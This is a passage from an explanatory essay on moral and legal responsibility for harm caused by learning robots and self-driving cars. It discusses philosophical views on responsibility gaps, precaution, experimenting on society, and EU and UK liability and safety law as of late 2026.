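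The same calculation shows a limit of the reply. If a better detector would cost €50 per robot each year, a company that thinks only of money will keep the old detector and pay for the injuries.

### What remains of blame

Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), accepts that the law can close the compensation gap by making one party liable for another's actions, dropping the requirement that harm be foreseeable, or paying victims from a public fund. But he thinks people also want a culprit. He cites experiments in which people punish rule-breakers even when they lose out by doing so, and match the punishment to how blameworthy the person is. On the usual theories of retribution, a person deserves punishment only for harm done on purpose, recklessly or through gross negligence. When a robot injures someone, people may look for someone who deserves punishment and find nobody.

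One danger is that blame will fall on whoever was nearest. After Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company. The operator behind the wheel pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly responsible because she had not been watching the road, but the company had designed a car that depended on her attention.

Philosophers disagree about whether this gap matters. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) argues that the wish to punish somebody comes from moral intuitions that don't deserve much trust, so people should learn to resist it. Danaher himself later welcomed some gaps in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, arguing that when every option is bad, leaving the decision to a machine can spare people guilt. His argument seems more convincing for an emergency in which any choice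 hurts someone than for a scald that a better test could have prevented.

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) reached a much stricter conclusion about autonomous weapons. Sparrow argued that war can be just only if somebody is responsible for the deaths in it, so armies should not use an autonomous weapon if neither the programmer nor the commanding officer nor the machine can fairly be held responsible for what it does. His argument doesn't transfer directly to a robot that clears tables, because it depends on the ethics of killing in war. But on his view, the lack of anyone responsible is a reason not to deploy the machine at all, and compensation alone would not remove that reason.

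Others deny that the technology creates a responsibility gap. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that the practice of holding someone responsible can adapt to new kinds of machine. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, suspect that much of the dispute repeats an older one about the role that feelings such as resentment play in blame. If they are right, learning more about robots won't settle the dispute over responsibility gaps.

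Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, find both sides too simple. They distinguish four gaps, which might look like this for the home robot:

- **Culpability:** the arm scalds the woman, and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse.
- **Moral accountability:** the people who built or use the robot cannot explain to her why the arm moved.
- **Public accountability:** a city council gives such robots to elderly residents but cannot explain to citizens how the robots make decisions, because a private supplier controls the software.
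- **Active responsibility:** the engineers don't regard preventing such harm as their job, or they lack the skill or motivation to do it.

Compensation for the scald doesn't close any of these gaps. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that liability does little to restrain a company rich enough to pay, and that it doesn't cover risky behaviour that happens to hurt nobody. For example, the makers owe the woman nothing when the detector fails to detect her but the arm doesn't hit her.

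They also answer Matthias by arguing that a manager who puts a car on public roads, knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour, is responsible for that decision even if she could not have foreseen the particular crash. In the home robot's case, the person responsible would be whoever approved the sale without asking how the detector performs around kettles. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want organisations to make such people easy to identify. For each relevant action of a system, at least one person should understand what the system can and cannot do, and accept that she may have to answer for what it does.

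People can also be to blame for what they do after an accident. Perhaps nobody at Cruise predicted that its car would drag a pedestrian, but in 2024 the company admitted to submitting a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

Somebody will still sometimes get hurt even though everyone did what they should. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare this to a bridge that collapses although its engineers took every reasonable precaution. Society accepts that nobody is to blame, provided the risk was as low as technically feasible and nobody bore an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in responsibility are acceptable, but object that engineers have settled standards of care for bridges and not for learning systems, and that experts who set the standard alone may be too lenient with their own profession.

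### What researchers and makers owe in advance

If people are to blame for careless decisions but not for a robot's unpredictable movements, they need to know what care requires. Part of the answer, according to the ETHICBOTS case study of 2008, is that researchers who develop learning robots owe the public an assessment of the risks and research into which errors are harmful and how to prevent them. An engineer who could not have known about a danger may therefore still have had a duty to contribute to that research.

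Marino and Tamburrini wanted scientists and their professional organisations to help write the rules for learning robots, and expected them to blow the whistle when necessary. They also wanted wider groups to take part, because questions such as who benefits from the robots and who can afford them are not technical. *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025) places more of the duty on companies. Companies should assess the risks thoroughly, including those from misuse, build in safeguards, and explain to users what their robots can't do. Universities should teach engineers to look for such risks.

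The precautionary principle is a rule for dealing with the uncertainty that remains after an assessment. On a strict reading, nobody may introduce a technology until they have shown that it is safe. No learning robot could meet this standard, since a finite number of tests cannot rule out a harmful error. The case study adopts a moderate reading, on which uncertainty about a serious harm is a reason for proportionate precautions and more research, but not automatically for a ban.

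It calls for extra caution in crowded places that change a lot. Change tends to raise a robot's error rate, and crowding puts people within its reach more often, so the two effects multiply. If a busy hospital corridor doubled the detector's miss rate and put people within reach ten times as often as in the flat, the robot would miss people 20 times as often.

### The cost of waiting

Precautions can also lead to deaths if they delay a robot that would have prevented more harm than it caused. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compared allowing driverless cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. It made the comparison under hundreds of combinations of assumptions about factors such as how quickly people would adopt the cars and how quickly the cars would improve. Early release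 saved more lives in the short run under nearly all the combinations and in the long run under all of them, in some cases by more than half a million.

Whether releasing slightly safer self-driving cars early saves lives overall depends partly on how the public reacts to their crashes. In an invented example, human drivers kill 100 people a year in some region. Cars that are 10% safer would kill 90, and cars that are 75% safer would kill 25. If the better cars arrive in five years either way, releasing the first ones now saves 50 lives. But suppose crashes in the early years frighten people into driving themselves for one more year before they accept the better cars. That delay would cause 75 more deaths, which is more than the 50 lives saved, so waiting would have been better.

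The case for early release is strong for cars because human drivers kill so many people, but it is much weaker for a robot that fetches tea. The makers would have to show how often people are hurt without the robot, for instance how many elderly people scald themselves pouring from a heavy kettle. They would also need evidence that their robot is safer, and a clean record over a few thousand movements is not enough. Kalra and Groves assumed the level of safety at which each policy allowed cars to be sold, so their study doesn't help a regulator judge whether a product has reached that level.

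The totals also don't show which people die. The 90 people who die under early release may not be among the 100 who would have died otherwise. Vallor and Bekey (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Self-learning Robots*, point out that a utilitarian might accept this exchange because fewer people die, whereas a Kantian would think it wrong to sacrifice people who never agreed to it. They also note that refusing to use such machines in driving and medicine carries serious risks too.

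### People who never agreed

Owners choose to buy a learning machine, but the people around it usually have no say. As Vallor and Bekey observe, Tesla's customers accept the risks of its driving software in return for convenience, but pedestrians and other drivers have not agreed to them. The woman's neighbour is in the same position when she visits for tea.

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, suggests treating the introduction of such a technology as an experiment on society. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), he proposes 16 conditions, which he derives from the ethics of medical research. Several of them translate directly into instructions for the home robot's makers:

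- They should use the robot in real homes only to learn what they can't reasonably find out in other ways, such as in simulation.
- They should contain the risks, monitor what happens, and be able and willing to stop.
- They should increase the number of homes gradually, so that a hidden fault hurts few people before they notice it.
- They should give vulnerable people extra protection, or leave them out unless they stand to gain particularly from the robot.
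- They should repair any harm or, if that is impossible, compensate for it.

The condition about vulnerable people poses a problem for assistive robots, because they are designed for frail people. Such a robot could still be acceptable if these people benefit most and its makers protect them better than they would protect a healthy adult.

Medical researchers need the consent of every participant. If testing a delivery robot on a public street required the same, any passer-by could veto it. Van de Poel therefore replaces individual consent with a set of conditions. People must be informed about the experiment and able to influence it and withdraw from it, and a democratically legitimate body must approve it.

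Withdrawal is the hardest of these to provide for bystanders. The neighbour can avoid the robot only if she stops visiting her friend or the friend switches it off when she arrives. Children in Austin had even less choice. When Waymo refused to keep its cars off the roads at school-bus hours, the school district could not impose the restriction itself, because only the state can regulate driverless cars in Texas. Approval by a state legislature, though it may be democratic, is a poor substitute for consent if the people most exposed can't get the terms changed when something goes wrong.

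### The law at the end of 2026

European Union law now deals with learning machines explicitly, but the rules start at different times:

| Law | Start | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Compensation for people whom defective products injure |
| Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) | 20 January 2027 | Safety requirements that machines must meet before sale |
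| AI Act, high-risk duties | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Risk management, data quality, human oversight and record-keeping |

The Product Liability Directive takes the approach that Marino and Tamburrini recommended. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. Software counts as a product, and a bystander has the same right to claim as the buyer. The older 1985 directive still covers products that were already on the market, so two identical robots may fall under different rules.

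Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, courts must consider how any ability to keep learning after the sale affects the product. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. This comes close to directly rejecting Matthias's third step, at least for compensation. A preamble isn't binding by itself, but courts use it to interpret the rest of the directive.

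Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when they sold the product. The directive removes this defence for defects caused by software and updates that remain under the manufacturer's control, and for failures to provide updates needed to keep the product safe. So if 1X's robots learn something dangerous from an update the company sends, 1X can't escape liability by arguing that they were harmless when sold.

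A different defence is more relevant to unpredictable harm. A manufacturer isn't liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made it impossible to discover the defect while the product was under its control. The defence depends on the knowledge available to anyone, not just the company's own. It would probably fail for the steam, because any engineer could have found the problem by boiling a kettle in front of the camera. It might succeed for an error that no existing test could have revealed. Member states may restrict the defence under certain conditions.

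An injured person might also be unable to prove that a neural network is defective. Courts can therefore order the maker to disclose evidence. They can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. But a robot can make a harmful error without being defective. If its detector misses a person once in a million movements, a court might find the robot as safe as anyone is entitled to expect, and the injured person would then get no compensation under the directive.

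The Machinery Regulation, which applies before anyone gets hurt, has special requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic". Makers must assess hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in the intended way, as far as they can foresee them at the time of sale. The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must always be able to correct it to keep it safe. An independent body must assess any self-evolving system that uses machine learning to perform a safety function.

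These requirements clearly suit a robot that learns after the sale, but they may not cover a detector that the makers trained once and then froze. The regulation also excludes household appliances that fall under EU laws on electrical or radio equipment, so the home robot's makers would first have to establish which law applies to it. A duty to assess foreseeable hazards is useful against carelessness, but it doesn't cover hazards that nobody could have foreseen.

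The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amending law postponed them to the dates in the table. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date in the table matters more for a robot's person detector, if the high-risk duties apply to that robot. The European Commission has also abandoned a directive, proposed in 2022, that would have made it easier to sue over AI when somebody was at fault. The EU has therefore done more to compensate victims than to help them show who was at fault.

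Britain has gone further for cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victims, who don't have to prove a defect or anybody's fault. Victims also don't have to wait for experts to settle whether anyone could have predicted the error. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

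A second British law, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, makes a company responsible for how each authorised self-driving vehicle drives. It generally protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for the vehicle's driving while it drives itself. Withholding safety information from the regulator, or giving it false information, can be a crime. The government plans to bring the whole system into operation in the second half of 2027. Both laws cover only road vehicles, so someone scalded by a home robot in Britain will still have to prove that the robot was defective or that someone was careless.
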